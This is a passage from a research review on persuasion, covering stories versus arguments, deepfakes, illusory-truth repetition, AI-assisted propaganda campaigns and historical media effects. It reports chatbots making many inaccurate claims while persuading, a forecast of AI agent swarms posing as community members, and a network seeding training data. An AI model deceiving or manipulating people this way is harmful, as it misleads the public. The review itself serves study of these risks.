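so 0.17 becomes 0.35. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, covered only films, television, radio and podcasts, and most of their comparisons were also with people who received no relevant message. Oschatz and Marker asked a harder question, which was whether a story persuades better than a message on the other side of the comparison that is not a story, such as a brochure.

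| Comparison | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story against no relevant message (Braddock and Dillard) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Film or broadcast story against no relevant message (Rahmani and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Story against non-story, immediately afterwards (Oschatz and Marker) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 | Not measured |
| Story against non-story, up to six months later (Oschatz and Marker) | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

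Stories clearly change people compared with no message, but their advantage over other messages is small. Oschatz and Marker put that advantage at 0.14 standard deviations across all outcomes immediately afterwards, which would place the average person who got the story ahead of about 56 per cent of those who got the other message. Neither of their figures for beliefs differs reliably from zero.

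Rahmani and colleagues also pooled 14 comparisons between stories and non-narrative messages with equivalent content, and found no reliable difference. Their estimate for attitudes was 0.44 in favour of stories, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 1.43. There are too few studies to tell whether stories are far better than plain messages or somewhat worse.

Comparisons of stories with statistics suggest that each may suit a different purpose. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. It recommends that campaigners choose between them according to their aim. Oschatz and Marker's results agree on beliefs and intentions, but they found stories more effective for attitudes. *Examining the Persuasive Effects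 of Health Communication in Short Videos* describes a Hong Kong experiment that compared two five-minute videos about flu vaccination, one telling a story and the other presenting information. The story made flu seem more threatening, but its viewers were no more likely to intend to get vaccinated or to do so.

Absorption in a story, known as transportation, may explain less of the story's persuasive effect than the theory implies. In *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014) pooled 76 articles and found that transportation correlated at 0.44 with attitudes that matched the story, 0.26 with beliefs and −0.20 with critical thoughts. These figures compare more absorbed people with less absorbed ones and don't show what a story adds to a plain message. Oschatz and Marker tried to explain that added effect with a model in which using a story raised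 transportation by 0.21 and each unit of transportation raised persuasion by 0.05. Transportation therefore contributed about 0.01 (0.21 × 0.05), while everything else about the story contributed 0.13. That leaves more than nine-tenths of the story's advantage unexplained, though transportation's true share could be larger because the model rests on seven studies and a rough questionnaire.

Stories also seem to persuade less outside the laboratory. The average effect in the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues was 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, where it did not differ reliably from zero. Many of the stories aimed to improve health or reduce prejudice, so these results don't show that a story designed to spread hatred would work equally well. But a story can persuade without being designed to. Programmes made to entertain had almost the same average effect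 (0.24) as those made to educate (0.23).

### What makes a story seem real

In research on stories, "realism" usually means perceived realism, which depends on whether characters act for understandable reasons and each event leads to the next. Green and Brock's "false notes" are failures of this kind of realism. A drawing can therefore be realistic in this sense, and a flawless synthetic video can be unrealistic if it shows a farmer setting fire to his own barn for no reason.

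People who are more absorbed in a story also tend to find it more realistic. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 undergraduates read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion, and those who were more absorbed rated the story as more realistic. The story was text, so photorealism played no part. Van Laer and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.27 between absorption and a story's verisimilitude, or likeness to truth. Neither result shows whether perceived realism causes absorption or the reverse, and people may simply judge a story more plausible because they are enjoying it.

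Lifelike pictures could even make a story seem less real, because any odd movement or expression is a new false note.

### Einstein and Curie as deepfakes

Two experiments compared text with deepfakes as ways of telling the same story. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie recounting their life or read the same account as text. The text absorbed people more, which led to higher ratings for perceived realism, credibility, identification with the scientist and enjoyment, and made people more willing to share the story. *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, another version of the paper, calls this a "reverse modality effect" because most researchers expected video to do better.

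*Deepfaking the Past* (Soto-Sanfiel and Fu, 2026) tested memory in 332 American participants, who either read first-person accounts by two scientists or watched deepfake accounts by the same two. They answered questions immediately and a week later. Both times, readers remembered more than viewers and thought the account truer. Belief in the account fell over the week in both groups, but faster among viewers.

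These results count against the idea that a lifelike face automatically makes a story more absorbing or believable. They provide little evidence about deception, however, because Einstein died in 1955 and hardly anyone could mistake a new video of him for a genuine recording. Some of the readers' better recall may also come from being able to slow down or reread. Neither experiment included an actor or a cartoon, so the problem could lie with deepfakes of dead scientists in particular rather than with lifelike video.

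Both experiments also kept the story constant and varied its delivery, so they cannot show whether a narrative is more persuasive than an argument.

### Stories written by AI

Generative AI can write a different story for every reader, and a few recent experiments have tested the effects. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents received AI-written messages about climate change that posed as letters from the future. The letters increased parents' empathic concern but did not make climate change feel more certain or more personally connected to them, and had no consistent effect on behaviour.

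In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote personalised stories with an AI that could suggest events they had not planned. According to the subtitle, these stories "make distant policy risks feel close". People can feel that a risk is closer without changing their view of the policy.

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) found that AI-written stories based on people's experiences earned more respect and trust than those based mostly on opinions. Forty-eight per cent of those who read a mixture of experience and opinion thought AI had written it, but so did 28 per cent of those who read a control text not written by AI. Several readers were upset when they learned that AI had written the stories.

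These experiments show that AI can write stories that persuade people, at least a little. To find out whether the story form is responsible, researchers have to compare stories with other kinds of persuasive messages from the same AI.

### Persuading by weight of facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared storytelling with factual argument in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model and its instructions. In one prompt, they told the model to present facts and evidence, and in another, to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives. In a basic prompt, they told it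 only to be as persuasive as possible.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Next-best prompt instead of basic prompt | 1.37 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Compared with a control group, a conversation shifted opinion by 8.34 points with the basic prompt and 10.60 with the information prompt. The information prompt beat the next-best prompt by 0.9 points, so it beat storytelling by at least that much. Tailoring the conversation to the participant's opinions or background added very little. The figure for computing power is an average across all the models. Among models that commercial developers had refined in their own ways, size had no reliable effect, and the persuasive effects of two similarly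 sized versions of GPT-4o differed by more than twice the average gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

The researchers then counted the factual claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims persuaded more people, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

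The models were also less accurate when they made more claims. With the information prompt, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other prompts. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate. In the average condition they made 5.6 claims, and 16 per cent were inaccurate. This amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

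The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods more likely appeared because a model asked for a great many facts runs out of accurate ones.

This is strong evidence for factual argument in conversation, but a weak test of storytelling. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and the consent form told participants they might be talking to an AI. A story told in short replies, with a participant interrupting every few lines, is also less absorbing than a film or a novel. The researchers randomised the prompts but did not directly randomise the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations could have helped persuade participants.

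### AI against expert human persuaders

A second team led by Hackenburg compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

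| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

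That restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so we can't tell from it alone which one mattered. Other results suggest it was the number of claims, which predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, for both human and AI persuaders. Accuracy again made little difference, and how many of a persuader's claims were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

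The human conversations provide a second test of storytelling, by people who did have experiences to share. In 71 per cent of the conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those led by facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the comparison groups storytelling with two quite different techniques.

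The AI could also change behaviour. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Most of this persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, and the participants were paid volunteers, so a canvasser on a doorstep or a trusted friend might persuade people much more effectively.

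### When a story or an argument has the advantage

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they first appear to, because an absorbing story gives people less reason to object, while a chatbot can answer the objections they raise. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A short video in a newsfeed can't reply to anyone, so it may persuade more by preventing objections than by supplying evidence.

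Willingness to take part also matters. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that conversations of that length would be hard to reproduce without paying people. Few voters will choose to spend that long arguing with a machine about housing policy, but many will watch a series for pleasure and pick up its view of the world. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract people who would avoid an open argument, even if stories persuade each person only slightly better.

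The subject may also make a difference. Participants in the chatbot research rated policies, where facts and figures are obviously relevant. Much political storytelling is instead about what a group of people is like. Rahmani and colleagues found some sign that stories have larger effects on prejudice than on other subjects, which would fit the large change that *The Birth of a Nation* produced in Crystal Lake.

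This reconciliation is plausible but largely untested. No experiment has offered the same people a fact-heavy conversation and an entertaining story, let them choose between the two, and then measured how far each shifted opinion across the whole group. Story and fact are also harder to separate than the experiments make them seem. The false account of the crosses in South Africa was a story with victims and killers, but it also made checkable claims about who was buried there and how many.

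### An experiment that would separate realism from narrative

Few studies vary realism and narrative independently in the same experiment. The Einstein and Curie experiments changed the delivery and kept the story, while the chatbot experiments changed the persuasive strategy and used only text. Comparing a filmed story with a written argument would not separate the two effects, because it changes both at once, and Rahmani and colleagues left such studies out of their meta-analysis.

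A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects of realism and storytelling. Researchers would make four short videos about one claim: a lifelike story, a lifelike argument, an animated story and an animated argument. All four would have the same length, voice and factual claims. In the story versions, the facts would appear as events in somebody's life, and in the argument versions, a speaker would list them. A fifth group would see nothing relevant. The figures below are invented and show how far each version shifts attitudes relative to the fifth group, in points on a 100-point scale.

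| | Argument | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Simple animation | 2 | 5 |
| Lifelike AI video | 3 | 8 |

Here, lifelike images add 1 point to the argument and 3 to the story, an average of 2. Telling a story adds 3 points in the animation and 5 in the lifelike video, an average of 4. Narrative would therefore matter twice as much as realism, but each would also strengthen the other. The size of that extra effect, which statisticians call an interaction, is

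(8 − 5) − (3 − 2) = 2 points

If realism and storytelling did not interact, realism would add as much persuasive power to a factual argument as to a story. If lifelike images helped the story but not the argument, both sides of the dispute would be partly right, and the most harmful material would be a lifelike video with a good plot.

Interactions require large samples to measure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of video's advantage over a transcript, the experiment would need about 780 people for each of the four videos. Detecting an interaction of the same size would require four times as many, or roughly 12,500 people in total. The researchers would also need to make a set of four videos for each of twenty or more claims, so that one unusually good script could not decide the result.

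Researchers should ask viewers separately whether the events happened, whether the claim is true and what they think of the people involved, then repeat the questions some weeks later. Adding two versions of the video, one with many factual claims and one with few, would test the rival explanation in the same experiment. Showing the same videos in a real newsfeed would provide the missing evidence on attention.

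## How repetition and volume add to the effect

Most of the experiments on deepfakes and stories showed each person a message once. Outside the laboratory, people tend to see a false claim again, in another post or a relative's message, and generative AI can produce new versions of it at almost no cost. The volume of messages could therefore do harm even if no single message is more persuasive than before.

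Psychologists usually explain the illusory truth effect by processing fluency: repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together. In some experiments, people learned to link ease with falsehood instead, and the effect reversed. According to a newer explanation, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement fits together better.

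### From trivia to false headlines

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, trace the research to a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino. Participants rated how true plausible statements seemed. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Two and four weeks later, they rated another list, half of which they had seen before. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, as much for false statements as for true ones.

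Later researchers found the same effect with product claims, rumours and opinions. Pennycook and colleagues tested it in 2018 with invented news headlines from the 2016 American election. A single earlier exposure made a headline seem more accurate, even to people whose politics it contradicted. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Vellani and colleagues in which participants were also more likely to share statements they had encountered before, apparently because they thought them more accurate. It adds that most such studies measure only perceived truth, so they can't show whether repetition specifically makes a statement seem truer or just makes people view it more favourably.

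Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). An earlier meta-analysis had found 0.53 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. Part of the difference comes from a correction for small studies with weak results, which seem to be missing from the literature.

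The 0.37 for repetition can't be compared directly with the 0.08 to 0.11 by which video beat a transcript in changing attitudes, so these figures don't show that repetition matters about four times as much as realism. The repetition studies mostly measure belief in trivia, which people have no stake in and know little about. They also typically average each person's ratings over many statements. Averages vary less than single answers, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger effect size.

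### What one more exposure adds

Few experimenters had repeated a statement more than three times, so Hassan and Barber ran two experiments that did. Participants read obscure but true statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting they were. A week later they rated how true these and some new statements were, from 1 to 6. The table gives the average ratings from the 51 people in the first experiment and the 57 in the second.

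| Earlier exposures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, one earlier exposure added 0.62 points (from 3.64 to 4.26). The next eight together added 0.52, or about 0.065 each, so the first exposure added between nine and ten times as much as each of these did on average. The last eighteen together added 0.09, or 0.005 each, which could easily be due to chance.

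Hassan and Barber call the curve logarithmic, which would mean that each doubling of the number of encounters adds the same amount. Their averages rise faster than that at the start. A logarithmic curve fitted to the second experiment rises by about 0.23 points per doubling, just over a third of what the first exposure actually added.

They also mention that Donald Trump said 86 times that construction of a wall on the Mexican border had already begun. Based on these figures, the later repetitions would have had very little effect on a supporter who had heard all the earlier ones. Most of their effect would have come from reaching people who had heard the claim once or never.

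Heavy repetition can also backfire. Koch and Zerback put the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect a persuasion attempt and trust the speaker less. A meta-analysis of advertising found that attitudes improved for about ten exposures and then got worse. Hassan and Barber saw no such decline, but their participants read about subjects such as giraffes and had no reason to suspect a campaign.

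### When repetition loses its force

Knowing the right answer gives little protection against repetition. Repetition raised belief in "The fastest land animal is the leopard" even among people who knew better. The evidence on absurd claims conflicts. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which repetition raised belief even in "The earth is a perfect square", while Ye and colleagues cite others that found no reliable effect for extremely implausible statements. Offering people money for accurate answers does not remove the effect either.

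What people do when they first see a claim seems to matter more. Ye and colleagues report that the effect shrinks if people judge the statement's accuracy at that point, or are warned beforehand that some statements may be false. It doesn't always disappear, since the participants in 1977 judged truth from the first session and still showed the effect. Hassan and Barber asked participants to rate how interesting each statement was, which doesn't require thinking about whether it is true, so they may have found a larger effect than they would have with a task that encouraged scepticism. People scrolling through a feed are probably closer to rating interest than to checking facts.

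Telling participants that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact, but labeling it "false" eliminated the effect. Labels about an unreliable source may help only if people remember them when they judge the claim, which recalls the Army's puzzling finding that opinions grew stronger over nine weeks. Repetition can also make information seem more fake when people are asked whether it is fake, according to *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*.

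### Repeated pictures and videos

Nearly all this research used written statements. Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?* describes an experiment mixing real photographs with AI-generated images. Participants later saw some of the same images among new ones, and the Israeli news agency TPS-IL reports that they were more inclined to accept the familiar ones as real. If so, besides any persuasive effect of its own, repetition may make images seem more genuine, and a mediocre fake could come to look like a recording through familiarity alone.

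The evidence on video is weaker. In *Social media news use amplifies the illusory truth effects of viral deepfakes*, Ahmed, Bee and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in eight countries and found that those who had already seen a deepfake were more likely to think its claim accurate. The link was stronger among people who got their news mainly from social media. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* presents this as cause and effect, but the researchers did not control who saw which deepfake. People who already believed a claim may have followed accounts that shared it, or wrongly remembered seeing the deepfake.

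Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, controlled exposure. They showed 110 people 40 videos from each of two collections, half of them fake, told them after each judgement whether they were right, and then showed the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent on one collection and from 59.5 to 68.2 per cent on the other, mostly because people missed fewer fakes. Since everyone got both the repetition and the answers, the answers may have hidden any tendency for familiar fakes to look genuine. The answers also helped surprisingly little, as people still misjudged almost a third of the videos after being told which were fake.

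None of these studies randomly varied how often people saw the same AI video without corrections and then measured belief in its claim. An experiment like Hassan and Barber's, with AI videos instead of trivia, would test this.

### Copies, variants and apparent agreement

A campaign can show people the same claim many times, tell many versions of one story, or make many speakers appear to agree. These three methods work differently, and AI changes the cost of each by a different amount.

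Repeating a message was easy long before generative AI, because a simple script can post the same sentence from a thousand accounts. AI helps mainly with translating the messages, and perhaps with timing them. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites research that found stronger effects when repetitions were spread out over time, which suits an operation that can keep posting for months.

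AI saves the most labor in producing variants. Videos of a hundred different weeping soldiers used to require a hundred performances. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per employee per week, which one person with current software could produce in a day.

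It is less certain whether variants have the same effect as copies. Research on the referential theory suggests that a repeated statement has to keep its meaning, so a reworded claim should still become more believable when repeated. But a hundred soldiers with different names and complaints share only a moral, so this finding may not apply to them. The closest evidence may be the prison films at Mooseheart, which seemed to have a cumulative effect although each had little effect alone. Variants could also avoid the suspicion that Koch and Zerback's readers felt, since nobody sees the same sentence seven times.

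Apparent agreement can mislead even a reader unaffected by fluency, because agreement among independent witnesses is real evidence. Suppose a reader gives a rumour a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks each witness is twice as likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, giving 32 to 9, or 78 per cent. If one operator wrote all five, they should count as one report, which gives 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. The only mistake of a reader who reaches 78 per cent is counting one speaker as five. To fake independent witnesses convincingly, an operator needs characters with consistent histories who answer when spoken to. This used to take a lot of human labour, much of which language models can now do.

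### A propaganda site that adopted AI

The best evidence of how AI affects an active influence operation comes from DC Weekly, a website run as part of a Russian campaign that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed it in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Then it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one about the article's "cynical tone" toward NATO and the American government.

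Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. Production had slumped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before the slump as their baseline to avoid inflating the figure. The articles also covered a wider mix of topics after the switch. The researchers acknowledge that other changes inside the operation may have contributed.

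The researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, before and after the site adopted AI, and tested their persuasiveness on 880 Americans. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. AI more than doubled the operators' output at about the same quality, but it did not make individual articles more persuasive than the professionally written ones they replaced.

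The study did not measure how many people read the extra articles, however. Wack and colleagues think the mass-produced articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. Among them, the operators planted more than a dozen carefully made false stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated that story. In this case, the volume of articles seems to have made a few well-chosen false stories more credible.

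### The wars in Iran and Ukraine in 2026

By 2026, mass production had spread to images and video. In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, Thompson (2026) counted more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos from two weeks of the war. They showed explosions that never happened, ruined streets that nobody had attacked and protests by soldiers who don't exist. The Decoder puts their combined audience in the millions. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* attributes over 145 million views in under two weeks to a coordinated campaign, though Cyabra sells software for tracking such campaigns and so has an incentive to report large numbers.

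Much of this content comes from people who want money or followers. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Facebook pages that post videos of invented American soldiers. Many of the videos open with a plea not to scroll past. One page, "America's Honor", started posting in July 2026 and had over 113,000 followers by early October. The videos change the faces but repeat the same characters, the lonely soldier and the grieving mother.

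In an analysis for the fact-checking network GADMO (2026), the news agency AFP found AI videos of men in Ukrainian uniform begging not to go to the front or describing a collapse. The videos often drew millions of views and had subtitles or captions in languages from Greek to Polish. Euromaidan Press reports that in 2026 the makers of Russian fakes moved to industrial production and began choosing characters from groups people trust. These fakes combine volume with a story and a speaker who seems trustworthy.

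DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined 26 linked channels that mixed real news about Ukraine and other conflicts with invented attacks. Some channels had synthetic newsreaders. Together the channels had 1.8 billion views, but one accounted for more than a billion, and the smallest had thirteen subscribers. Some videos had fewer than ten views. Several channels were years older than the AI content, so their lifetime totals would include views of anything posted earlier.

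### A forecast about AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of a more organised threat. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Such agents could join communities, befriend members and gradually create the impression that most people there hold a particular view. One operator might run thousands of these agents, whereas paying people to maintain that many characters is expensive.

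This is a forecast, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say the harms they describe depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from AI-written content, as at DC Weekly, and from networks of invented people that humans manage centrally. They expect teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and AI supplying translation, variety and scale.

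### Whether more content means more exposure

People have limited time, so a new fake has to displace something else they would have watched. Suppose someone sees 200 posts a day, two of them false, in a feed that picks posts at random. They will see about four false posts a day if AI doubles the supply of false posts alone, but still two if it doubles the supply of every kind of post. Real feeds choose posts based on what has held people's attention before, so someone with no taste for false stories may see none of the increase, and someone who seeks them out may already have had more than they could watch.

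Simon and Altay's case against panic rests partly on this point about demand, and the Russian operation of 2016 supports it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite a finding that 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the operation's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Showing more posts to that 1 per cent would have added little, because the effect of repetition levels off. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* also cites research suggesting that most exposure to such material reinforces what voters already believe.

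The objection is strong against simple flooding but weaker in two situations. First, success online is very uneven, as the YouTube channels show, so a producer of cheap videos can profit from one hit among thousands of failures. Second, supply matters more when people want news and reliable reports are scarce. Brookings describes such a gap at the start of the Iran war, when false material spread before credible reports arrived and platforms such as X paid users according to how often people saw their posts. Some mass-produced material may also serve its purpose without human readers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of domains with few visitors, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

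View counts alone don't measure a claim's effect on belief. Twenty-seven million views could mean 27 million people who each saw the claim once, or one million who each saw it 27 times. On Hassan and Barber's figures, the wide distribution would add 27 million × 0.62, or about 16.7 million points of belief, when those people next saw the claim. The narrow one would add 1 million × 1.23, or 1.23 million, so the same number of views could have nearly fourteen times the effect when spread across more people.

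Platforms have the records needed to tell whether supply or attention does more to limit how often people see false claims. Researchers would need to group all versions of a claim together, then measure how often each person saw any of them, for how long, and from how many apparently separate accounts. If supply is the main limit, more people should see a false claim for the first or second time after its promoters adopt AI. If attention is the main limit, AI versions should mostly replace older falsehoods in the feeds of the same people.

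Such records would not show whether the exposures changed anyone's mind, since people who often see a claim may already have believed it. To test this, a platform could limit how many versions of a claim a randomly chosen group of users sees, leave other users' feeds unchanged, and survey both groups some weeks later. Varying the number of apparent speakers separately from the number of posts would also show whether fake agreement persuades people more than repetition alone.

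## How source, group and local setting decide who is persuaded

A message can persuade most of one audience and almost nobody in another, even if both see it equally often. Setting explains part of the difference. People give more weight to speakers they trust, and they accept a claim more readily when it fits what their group already believes. They also discuss the message afterwards with friends and relatives, who can strengthen or undo its effect.

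Experiments on deepfakes have tested how trust in the speaker affects persuasion. In the hit-and-run study, for example, the fabricated witness was more persuasive as a respected doctor than as a convicted fraudster. But participants usually watch alone and answer questions within minutes, so these experiments provide very little evidence about discussion afterwards. Older propaganda research and the history of a film that toured the United States from 1915 provide more.

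### Three conditions for effective propaganda

Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist who ran a research bureau at Columbia University, came to doubt in the late 1930s that mass media change many minds by themselves. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) traces this doubt to his work on educational radio. Broadcasters hoped to reach people with little schooling, but most of their listeners were well educated, and the intended audience preferred light entertainment. Lazarsfeld advised educators to organise listeners community by community, with guided discussion of the programmes.

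In 1940 Lazarsfeld's team studied voters in an Ohio community. Few changed their minds during the campaign, and the media mainly reinforced what they already thought. *The People's Choice*, the 1944 book about the study, suggested that media messages often first reach "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely and pass the messages on to their social circles. This idea became famous as the two-step flow. Pooley calls the chapter that proposed it speculative, so it began as an interpretation of the voting study rather than a tested result.

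In a 1948 essay, *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*, Lazarsfeld and the sociologist Robert Merton named three conditions that help propaganda succeed. The first, monopolisation, means that no competing message reaches the audience. The second, canalisation, means directing attitudes people already have instead of replacing them. Advertisers do this when they persuade someone who already brushes their teeth to switch brands. The third, supplementation, means backing up the media with personal contact, such as local meetings. Lazarsfeld and Merton thought the Nazis had relied mainly on local organisation and violence, with the media in a supporting role.

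These ideas came from research on short campaigns, partly because sponsors wanted to know how to run them. Pooley describes how Lazarsfeld's bureau applied much the same findings to educational radio, wartime morale, racial tolerance and finally the Cold War, depending on who funded the work. A study of one election campaign can show that few voters switched sides, but it would miss attitudes that changed over ten years.

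Later research on Nazi radio supports the second condition. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) compared areas with different access to radio. After the Nazis had established their rule, anti-Semitic broadcasts led to more attacks on Jews and more denunciations by ordinary citizens. The broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and they had a negative effect where it had been low. The regime controlled radio everywhere, so a near-monopoly was evidently not enough to persuade people. The quality of the broadcasts cannot explain the difference either, because the message was similar across areas.

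### *The Birth of a Nation* on tour

D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation*, the film that increased prejudice among pupils in a 1931 classroom test, first toured the United States between 1915 and 1919. It follows a northern and a southern family through the Civil War and its aftermath. Its hero founds the Ku Klux Klan, and at the climax Klansmen rescue a white woman from a mixed-race kidnapper. The film lasted three hours and needed special projectors and an orchestra, so companies of 50 to 100 people took it from town to town. About 10 million people saw it in its first two years.

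The economist Desmond Ang used this slow tour to estimate the film's effects. Ang's paper *The Birth of a Nation* (2023) dates the film's arrival mainly from 6,266 newspaper advertisements and finds that it had reached 621 of roughly 3,100 counties by the end of 1919. Ang then compared the change in violence in each county after the film arrived with the change in other counties in the same state.

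Ang could not use that method for the Klan, which had disbanded in the nineteenth century and had only five known new chapters before the end of 1919. Instead, Ang compared counties that had a theatre in 1914, the year before the film's release, with counties that had none. A theatre made a screening much more likely. If theatres had no other connection with the later Klan, any difference in Klan chapters between otherwise similar counties must be due to the film.

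To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose counties with a theatre were 30 percentage points more likely to get the film and 20 points more likely to have a Klan chapter later. The estimate would then be that the film raised the chance of a chapter by 20 ÷ 30, or 67 points. But if 5 of those 20 points came from some other feature of towns with theatres, the correct answer would be 15 ÷ 30, or 50 points. Dividing by a fraction such as 0.3 magnifies any such error, in this case from 5 points to about 17.

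| Outcome | Average across all counties | Estimated increase due to the film | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynching in a given week, first month after arrival | 0.03% | 0.11 points | 0.06 |
| Race riot in a given week, first month after arrival | 0.009% | 0.034 points | 0.30 |
| Klan chapter by 1930 | 31% | 66 points | Below 0.001 |

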